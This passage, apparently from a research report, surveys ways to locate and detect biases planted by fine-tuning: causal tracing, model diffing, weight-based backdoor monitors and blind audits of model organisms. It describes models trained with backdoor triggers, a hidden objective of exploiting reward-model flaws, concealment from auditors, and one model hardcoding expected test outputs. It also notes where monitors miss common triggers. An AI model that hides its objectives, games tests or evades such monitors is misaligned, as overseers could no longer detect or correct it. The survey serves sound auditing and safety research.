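Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether finding where a model carries information helps to change that information. They used causal tracing, the method Huang and colleagues later applied to anchoring, to locate 652 facts in GPT-J. They then edited one MLP block at a time to replace each fact with a false one, for example changing a university's location from Spain to Sweden.

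At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. The average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing and strengthening facts. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

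They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. In the original toy model, layer 4 contributes nothing to the bias, but a researcher could rewrite it to subtract 2*h* from the estimate. The answer would then be 6 kg after a high anchor, a low anchor or none. This edit removes the bias completely and changes nothing else, so it passes the test at the start of this section even though the bias came from layers 2 and 3. A successful edit to a layer therefore shows that the bias can be corrected there, not that it originated there. Deleting layer 4 would have had no effect, which would have correctly indicated that the layer doesn't contribute to the bias.

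Later studies suggest that whether localisation helps depends on what is traced. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that editing the parts found by tracing effects on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model. Editing only the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, worked better. The old answer was then less likely to return when they asked in a multiple-choice format or retrained the model on some of the old facts. An edit against anchoring would need similar tests, because it might work for the slot machine but fail when the same number appears in another sentence.

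How well tracing predicts where an edit will work also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing scores and editing success across layers in one model, but only 0.33 in another. Three localisation methods agreed with one another in both models, so agreement between methods does not guarantee that an edit will work best in the layers they identify.

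Trying a weak version of the intervention first may be an easier way to judge its effects. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the response to a small push predicted the effects of stronger ones, while localisation without an intervention added little to the prediction.

None of these comparisons can show whether a localisation method found the right place, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one attribution method against another is circular, since it measures only whether they agree. It instead chooses which parameters will store certain information before training the model on it, so that researchers can compare a method's results with a known location.

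## Finding an unknown bias by comparing a model with its base

The methods described so far all start from a known bias, so a researcher can compare prompts with and without the cue. A researcher who doesn't know what the fine-tuning taught can't write such prompts, but can give the same text to the fine-tuned model and its base and look for differences. Researchers call this *model diffing*.

The simplest version compares the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real chat prompts and used two automatic methods to describe the differences. Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. That assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts,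 so the methods instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

Anchoring would be hard to catch for the same reason. Few chat prompts contain an irrelevant number followed by a request for an estimate, and a reader who saw an answer of 8 kg would have little reason to suspect that it should have been 6 kg. This is a good reason to compare the models' activations or weights as well as their outputs.

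### Offsets in activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. They call this shift a bias, but it is a roughly constant change in the activations and not a pull towards a cue, so *offset* is a less confusing word for it. Their method has four steps:

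1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and save the activations at the first five tokens, halfway through the network.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts.
3. Decode the average difference into words.
4. Add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary chat prompts, and see what it writes.

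The second step gives the offset:

offset at a position = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)

Averaging the activation changes across texts removes whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and fine-tuning changes them on three texts by (1.2, 0.5), (0.9, −0.7) and (0.9, 0.2). The average change is (1.0, 0). The changes in the second coordinate cancel out, leaving only the shift common to all three texts.

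They decoded the offset with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope starts with a prompt that lists words in identical pairs, which leads the model to repeat words. The researcher then overwrites the last token's activation with a scaled version of the offset, and the model outputs the words that the offset most resembles. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". Steering with the offset was just as revealing. When they steered the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

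Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers fine-tune to show a known behaviour. These were made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 decoded words related to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of training.

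The experiment measured how much the offsets help an investigator guess the aim of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 acted as the investigator, and in some conditions it could also send prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. Another model graded its guesses from 1 to 5. The table shows how often GPT-5 found the broad aim (a grade of at least 2) and how often it also got the details (at least 4).

| What the investigator had | Broad aim | Details |
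|---|---|---|
| Offsets and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Offsets only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no offsets | 39% | 1% |

By these figures, the offsets made the investigator more than twice as good at finding the broad aim. The paper also reports that the investigator became over 30 times better at finding specific details, but that ratio is imprecise because the baseline success rate was only about 1%.

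### Why training leaves an offset

Minder and colleagues explain the offset as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes makes all of them easier to predict, so the model learns to apply it to all text, including text on other subjects.

They tested this by cancelling the offset while the model read text. With *d* as the offset scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation's component along *d* with the base model's:

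new activation = fine-tuned activation + (base activation · *d* − fine-tuned activation · *d*) × *d*

After the replacement, three small models all became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models became slightly better, as the overfitting account predicts, but the Gemma model did not. The difference between two of the base model's own activations is a stricter control than a random direction. Repeating the replacement along such differences had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models.

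If a shared topic causes the offset, mixing in text on other topics should weaken it. Researchers tested this by keeping 40,000 fine-tuning examples and adding up to 80,000 pretraining texts. One pretraining text for every ten examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 on any model. With twice as many pretraining texts as examples, steering with the offset had little effect, although a few relevant words still appeared with Qwen.

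Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the trace faded. The models trained on harmful advice are more informative, because mixing in unrelated chats weakened their offsets but only slightly lowered their rates of misaligned answers. A behaviour can therefore survive when most of the offset is gone. The offset is good evidence of what the training data were about, but not that the learned behaviour is located along the offset's direction.

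### Changes in the scores of words

The same comparison works on logits, the scores a model computes for each possible next token before one is selected. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's. It does this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token makes the list. A token can score highly even if neither model would have generated it at those positions.

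This simple count found more relevant words than the offsets did at every level of mixing, including two pretraining texts per example. It uses only logits, so it cannot locate anything inside the network, but it can suggest what to look for.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. With ordinary web text, the method produced words related to at least a third of the claims. These words included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Other claims showed up only with particular kinds of text. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method produced colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. With school maths problems, it revealed a claim about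 writing probabilities as odds.

Matching words to biases is easier for someone who already has the list of 52. The token "math" counts as a hit for the claim that reward models give higher scores to answers reassuring users that maths can be difficult, but an investigator who saw only "math" would be unlikely to guess that. Anchoring is even harder to find, because no particular word is associated with it. If someone had strengthened a model's anchoring with thousands of examples about slot machines and pelicans, the method might return "casino" and "bird" without indicating that the numbers mattered.

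### The largest directions in a weight change

Activations and logits show only the differences between the models that the chosen text triggers. The weights contain the whole change, though in a form that is harder to read. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most.

A weight matrix *W* turns an activation *a* into an output *Wa*. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by Δ*W*, then for the same input

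change in output = *W*(fine-tuned) *a* − *W*(base) *a* = Δ*W a*

We can then ask which input, among all those of length 1, makes this change largest. Singular value decomposition (SVD) answers this. It finds an input direction *v*₁, an output direction *u*₁ and a size σ₁ for the largest change, then the largest change among inputs perpendicular to *v*₁, and so on. For any input,

Δ*W a* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *a*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *a*)*u*₂ + …

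Suppose the base matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the fine-tuned matrix has the rows (4, 1.6) and (4, 1.3). Then Δ*W* has the rows (3, −0.4) and (4, 0.3). Its columns, (3, 4) and (−0.4, 0.3), are perpendicular, since 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.3 = 0, and in that case we can read the decomposition straight from them:

| | Input direction *v* | Size σ | Output direction *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
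| Second | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

For the input (1, 1), fine-tuning changes the output by 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (2.6, 4.3), which matches multiplying the input by Δ*W*. The first direction accounts for 25/25.25, or 99%, of the sum of squared sizes, which researchers call the energy of the change. Someone who knew only *u*₁ would therefore know almost everything about what this fine-tuning can add to the output.

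Zhong and Raghunathan apply this to the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP block. They keep the top 20 output directions of each matrix, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. While the model processes ordinary traffic, they record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. If a new text produces a cosine outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range. In the example, if the cosine with *u*₁ has so far stayed between −0.1 and 0.4, an activation of (2, 1) sets off the alarm, because its cosine is 0.89.

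If *n* ordinary texts arrive in random order, the newest has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the rule's chance of a false alarm on that text is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts, though the actual rate can be much lower if the same unusual texts set the records on many directions.

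#### How often it catches a trigger

The main test used models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Their behavior resembles a cue-dependent bias more closely than that of the cake models does. The table shows how many triggered runs the monitor flagged by the end of the answer and how often it flagged ordinary chats. Each row covers a different fine-tuning method or trigger type, and the rows for full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are averages over several models.

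| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Triggered runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BadNet | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | CTBA (composite) | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | MTBA (multiple) | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Sleeper | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | VPI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | BadNet | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | CTBA (composite) | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | MTBA (multiple) | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | BadNet | 99.81% | 0.70% |

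The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.67%. On each of the five models trained by reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered runs, while a simpler alarm based on how much the two models' activations differed caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

It did less well on models fine-tuned to forget a topic, a process called *unlearning*. It flagged 91% of questions about the Harry Potter books for a model that had unlearned them, and 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking for a model that had unlearned those topics.

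The weak LoRA result is the most relevant to anchoring. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the ordinary chats. The monitor did much better when they trained a model with rarer trigger words. If a trigger is common in ordinary chats, its effects on the activations become part of the normal range. Irrelevant numbers appear in ordinary chats all the time, so the monitor would probably not flag an anchor's effect.

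### One direction or many

In the two-by-two example, a single direction accounted for almost all of the change. If fine-tuning usually worked this way, learned biases would be much easier to locate, because researchers would need to find only one vector and the places where the model adds it.

Some LoRA adapters behave this way. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned the MLP block of a single layer in Gemma-3-12B with adapters of rank 64. The tasks included consistently choosing risky options and predicting the outputs of an unnamed mathematical function. For each adapter, they compared the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pointed along the same line, although the adapter could have used 64 dimensions. Replacing the adapter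 with one fixed vector preserved much of the behaviour, and vectors trained from scratch worked about as well as adapters.

Different vectors at different layers can teach a model the same behaviour, so finding one shows where a particular training run put the behaviour, not that it has one natural location. The researchers chose the layer, and for the risky choices any layer from about 20 to 30 worked roughly as well as adapting all of them. Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity to one another.

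A low-rank change can also be spread across many parts of a model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained an adapter of the lowest possible rank to make Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reason step by step. It recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. But the adapter had a separate direction for each of seven matrices in all 64 layers, 448 in total. Removing its parts one layer at a time had the most effect in the middle and late layers, and removing all its MLP parts did more harm than removing all its attention parts. Steering with individual directions was inconclusive, because they needed more than 50 times their normal strength to have much effect.

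*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise found that rank-1 updates to the MLP layers were enough to make a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model safe, and inferred that safety tuning is inherently low-rank. But the experiment shows only that a low-rank solution exists. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't restricted to low-rank updates and may spread the same behaviour over far more directions.

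*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) fully fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on multi-step procedures such as booking travel, then decomposed the changes in its 252 weight matrices. The changes had an average effective rank of 888, meaning that they were spread over roughly that many directions, and the top 128 directions held only 42.5% of the energy. Energy measures the size of a change and not its importance, so a small share could still produce most of the behaviour. LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on these tasks, but too low a rank can't be the whole explanation, because its scores on the travel task fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank increased.

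The adapter's rank can even affect what a model learns. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure computer code also became misaligned on other subjects when the adapter had a low rank, but hardly did so at rank 64. The paper suggests that a low-rank adapter has to use a broad tendency the model already has, while a larger one has room to learn the narrow skill separately. A bias planted with a small adapter may therefore have a simpler location than it would after full fine-tuning. Small adapters don't explain the offsets that Minder and colleagues found, since full fine-tuning left slightly stronger ones than LoRA did.

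### A preference that depends on one word in the prompt

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, came closest to locating a learned preference that depends on the prompt. They studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model instructed to love some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a second model picks up the preference when fine-tuned only on those numbers.

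Every training example for their Qwen2.5-7B models included the same system prompt, which began by stating that the model is Qwen. The preference largely depended on that prompt. After training with a rank-32 adapter on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, the model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt.

Because an adapter is separate from the original weights, Nief and colleagues could switch it on at some tokens and off at others. For the cat and eagle preferences, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while switching it on at every other token left very little. They narrowed the effect further to the MLP blocks in the first half of the network. At ranks below 64, the first singular direction of the adapter's matrices alone also produced most of the effect.

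This result locates the preference unusually precisely, down to the altered weights, layers, token and direction, and the tests covered both sufficiency and necessity. It also fits Loos and Eberle's suggestion that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at tokens that were the same in every training example. But when Nief and colleagues copied the MLP outputs into the model without the adapter, copying them at many other token positions also produced the preference, though copying at the last position did not. This training run had attached the signal to "Qwen", but the network could also use it from other positions. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, so its precise location may be a product of the training method.

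Switching adapters on and off in this way would work well for studying anchoring. If fine-tuning had increased the effect of the slot machine's 114 on the model's estimate, an experimenter could switch the adapter on only at the number, or only at the last token, and measure how much the estimate shifts each time. The experimenter would still need to know the cue beforehand.

### Biases that appear only with a cue

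The toy model shows why comparing activations could fail to reveal an unknown anchoring bias. Suppose again that fine-tuning makes layer 3 add 3*h* to the estimate instead of 2*h*. Without an anchor, *h* is zero, so the two models compute the same thing on unrelated text and the offset is zero.

The weights do differ. Layer 3 acts on the pair (*e*, *h*), and fine-tuning changed its matrix by adding one with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The only singular direction of this change takes *h* as input and writes to *e*, which fully describes what fine-tuning did. An investigator who didn't know what *h* and *e* meant would still have to find texts that activate them. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method would not help much, because it tracks the output direction, which here is the estimate *e* and varies widely in normal use. Monitoring the input direction, *h*, would be more revealing because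 it responds only to anchors.

A constant offset can still produce behaviour that depends on a cue. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made Gemma choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise, even though they added the same vector to the last token every time. Attention probably explains this. A head attends to an earlier token when a *query* computed at the current position matches a *key* computed at the earlier one. For example, the vector might change the query so that each attention score rises by 4 times the key's first coordinate. If that coordinate is 1 for the trigger and 0 for all other tokens, the vector changes the attention scores only when the trigger is present. Consistent with this, the trigger stopped working when they restored the original queries at the last token in every layer.

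Fine-tuning could strengthen anchoring in the same way, by making the last token attend more to numbers. If the model applied that change at every position, the change would leave an offset vector even on text without an anchor. Decoding this vector into words might not help, though, because the words show what it resembles rather than what it makes attention heads attend to. Wang and colleagues could interpret the decoded words for many of their risk and safety vectors, but not for the vectors from their other tasks.

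#### After broad instruction tuning

Instruction tuning covers so many topics that no single topic leaves an offset. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of one. The one apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen3-1.7B, such as "under the condition", whose relevance is doubtful. Without the developers' training data, they judged relevance against a public instruction dataset, so they could have missed something specific to these models. But the method still found false facts when they compared a base model with a chat model that had also learned them. This shows that narrow training can be detected despite the much larger change from instruction tuning.

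Comparing the model's weights with its base's finds more. Zhong and Raghunathan ran instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama on a million chats, and had GPT-5.1 describe the chats that scored highest and lowest on each direction found by the weight comparison. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen but only one or two in the other models. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. These usage rates are the convincing evidence, because even a random direction's highest- and lowest-scoring chats may have something in common. The method also missed political content, which made up as much as 3.7% of the sampled OLMo training data but appeared in no direction's description.

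These descriptions cover topics and styles, while anchoring is a relation between one part of a prompt and the answer. Anchoring may also be a small part of what instruction tuning changes. Owusu and colleagues found only a modest increase in the effect of low anchors in Qwen, and such a change may not be among the 20 largest directions in any matrix.

Other methods avoid both averaging over texts and ranking by size. A *crosscoder* splits the activations of two models into a shared set of features, and researchers look for features that only one model uses. A feature that is active only after an irrelevant number could show up this way if the crosscoder's training text contains enough examples. Barez and colleagues describe a related approach that retrains one set of features in stages, changing the model and the data separately, to help distinguish what fine-tuning added from what reflects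 the new data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents features found in only one model as leads that need testing by other means.

For cue-dependent biases, the choice of text may matter more than the choice of method. Kocher and colleagues found the claim about Spanish answers only after switching from general web text to text that included Spanish. An investigator who suspects a cue-dependent bias but doesn't know which one could insert irrelevant numbers, opinions and earlier answers at random into ordinary questions, and measure how much more each insertion changes the fine-tuned model's logits than the base model's. If numbers produced an especially large difference between the models, the investigator could write the pair of prompts that patching and circuit tracing require.

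## Blind audits of models with planted biases

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base may turn up suspicious words or directions, but in an ordinary model nobody knows which of them reflect a real bias or how many biases the comparison missed. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour. They confirm that the behaviour appears, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what was planted, and check the auditor's report against it.

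To pass, an auditor has to describe the planted behaviour, and sometimes its cause, but doesn't have to name the layers, heads or directions that carry it. The people who planted the behaviour usually couldn't check such an answer, because they chose the training data and not the mechanism that training would produce. Audits therefore test detection directly, and give evidence about where a bias is located only through the success or failure of tools that read particular activations.

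### Four teams and a hidden objective

Later studies build on the audit that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 flaws, and Kocher and colleagues later searched for the same claims. One was the claim about chocolate in recipes, and another was that reward models penalise answers that advise seeing a doctor.

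They then fine-tuned the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also began to exploit the other five, which no training example had demonstrated. It exploited new flaws described only in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often than it adopted preferences that similar articles attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues concluded that the model had a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

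Four teams audited the model. To pass, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, which was one of the five untrained behaviours. The explanation had to mention the flaws in reward models, and the team had to list more than 90% of those flaws. The table gives the total hours each team worked before discovering that the model had learned about the flaws.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours |
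|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd answers, then sparse autoencoder | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Odd answers, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Not discovered | 70+ |

The three successful teams all had the training data and succeeded by finding the invented documents in it, which made up about 450 of 4.5 million text sequences. Team 3 never used the weights. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data and found less than 15% of the behaviours, so its failure doesn't show that an auditor has to look inside the model.

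The times are also hard to compare. The organisers split one team into Teams 1 and 2 because one member had found the documents in 90 minutes, so Team 1's result is the work of that one researcher.

### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list:

activation ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly every *f* equal to zero

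Each direction *d* is called a feature, and *f* is its activity. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), and training favours the second because it uses only one feature. Marks and colleagues used an SAE with a million features in their follow-up analysis. A researcher learns what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

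Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features active at its full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

A much simpler method could have done the SAE's job here, so the SAE may not have exposed hidden knowledge even though it appeared to. Marks and colleagues later used a small unrelated model to rank the training texts by similarity in meaning to that sentence, and an invented document came 20th. This search didn't use the audited model, so it couldn't have revealed anything hidden there. The SAE feature may likewise have responded only to text about AI behaviour.

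Other results are harder to explain this way. When the input was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, the SAE still led to relevant features, while the search usually failed. Two relevant features were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary chats. However, Marks and colleagues thought to check these markers only after noticing one of the features there, and a blind auditor might not have checked them.

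Marks and colleagues also steered the model with individual features to see which ones affected the planted behaviours. Features related to reward-model flaws had large effects, but adding them made some behaviours less likely instead of more likely. The researchers could not explain this. The features are evidently connected to the behaviours, but the steering results are too irregular to identify them as the source.

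### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama-3.3-70B and released it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO model also exploited flaws they had held out of this training, while a version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

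Their copy revealed its objective less often than the original model did. Marks and colleagues got the original to reveal information about its flaws in 11.4% of attempts when it continued a text about the assistant, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's messages. In the copy, both rates fell to almost zero after training against disclosure.

An SAE trained on the original Llama still had a feature that was active where the new model exploited a flaw, for example when it quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended a film. The feature was also active on the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model had learned a shared mechanism for these behaviours.

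If so, fine-tuning attached many habits to a direction that already existed, which would be informative about where the habits are located. But in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, and population figures and decimal places are fairly technical. Running the original Llama on the same transcripts would show how much of the activity comes from the text alone, and suppressing the feature would show whether the habits depend on it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped in one.

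### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One model and four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B with 14 planted behaviours among them. They also replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

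Some models learned each planted behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. Every model was then trained not to disclose the behaviour, either with only examples of discreet answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalised revealing ones. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gives four models per behaviour.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It passed if another model judged that any guess matched. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows the overall success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for ordinary chat with particular tools added.

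| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prefilled answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

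The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. In each, a second AI model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat.

Five tools used activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on the models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 on those that had learned from demonstrations.

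The advantage on document-trained models may come partly from how they were trained. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when asked to continue one, which would help explain why text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier document-trained models. Its activations may also represent a description of the behaviour, in addition to whatever produces it. Fine-tuning for helpfulness wouldn't normally include a document stating that the model is too easily swayed by irrelevant numbers.

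#### A behaviour that depends on the user

One of the 14 behaviours needs a cue in the prompt. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. The SAE, logit lens and oracle read activations from 50 general prompts, so if none of the prompts mentioned Anthropic, those activations may have contained little trace of the behaviour.

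Having the model write the user's messages worked much better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations. The imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the auditor what cue to test. The same method might work for anchoring if the fine-tuning data contained many stray numbers, because the imagined users might then mention slot machines before asking about pelicans. It is less promising if anchoring grew stronger during ordinary instruction tuning and the data contained no such examples.

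The planted behaviour closest to an anchoring-type bias is deferring to users who are wrong. The auditor identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri's summaries. However, with the same summaries, the auditor identified another planted behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, in only 37 runs, down from 60.

### Why useful evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the audit. Sometimes the auditor didn't use the tools it had. It never called the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

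Tools could also mislead the auditor. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor used its limited budget to investigate them. With Petri's summaries, the auditor asked the model only about a third as many questions as it did without them, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

Even accurate evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE results included a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was close to the answer, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In an audit for anchoring, a feature for casinos or three-digit numbers would be just as easy to misread, because the bias is in how the number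 affects a later estimate.

The tools helped with one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation but not of regulation in general. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs; the SAE raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14. The SAE features mentioned AI governance, which gave the auditor what it needed, a topic that suggested a test: ask about AI laws and compare the answers with those on other laws. Two of the tools with automatic prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so even here the activations weren't essential.

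These success rates depend on the auditor as well as the tools, and a stronger auditor model might have used the evidence better. The benchmark also has no models without a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often an auditor would report a bias that isn't there.

### Planted biases in clinical reasoning

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases closer to the ones in this report in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA so that a detail about the patient would change its answers to medical multiple-choice questions. In separate models, they planted three links:

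- If the patient is a woman, diagnose rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient is young, choose aggressive treatment.
- If the patient is Asian, choose a low dose.

Wang and colleagues measured these biases in the same way as an anchor, with and without the cue. The patient has the relevant characteristic in the *trigger set* but not in the *counterfactual set*, and the rest of the question stays the same. These are not anchoring-type biases as defined here, because being young doesn't suggest a treatment in the way that 114 suggests a number.

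Before training, the model chose the low dose for 25.6% of Asian patients and 24.4% of others, so it had almost no bias. To count as successful, a fine-tuned model had to choose the low dose for at least 60% of Asian patients and at most 30% of others. The 30% limit excludes models that had learned to prefer low doses for everyone.

Wang and colleagues made the biased answer medically correct in half of the trigger examples. If it had always been correct, the model could have taken another shortcut, learning medicine and ignoring the patient's race. If it had always been wrong, the model would have lost too much medical knowledge.

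#### Comparing training methods

The researchers trained models to imitate the biased answers or to prefer them through DPO, with or without ordinary chats mixed in. They also tried *merging*, which moves a fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

With a LoRA adapter, this means using *W* + *qBA* instead of *W* + *BA*. One model's age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but fell below the threshold at *q* = 0.6.

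They scored each successful model on how closely it matched the original in general knowledge, chat quality, medical accuracy, the style of its written reasoning, and the absence of a readable offset in its activations. A score of 1 means the model is indistinguishable from the original on all five.

| Training method | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias | Successful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
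| Imitation | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.937 | 24 of 72 |
| Imitation, chats mixed in | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.940 | 13 of 72 |
| DPO | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 34 of 72 |
| DPO, chats mixed in | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.979 | 34 of 72 |
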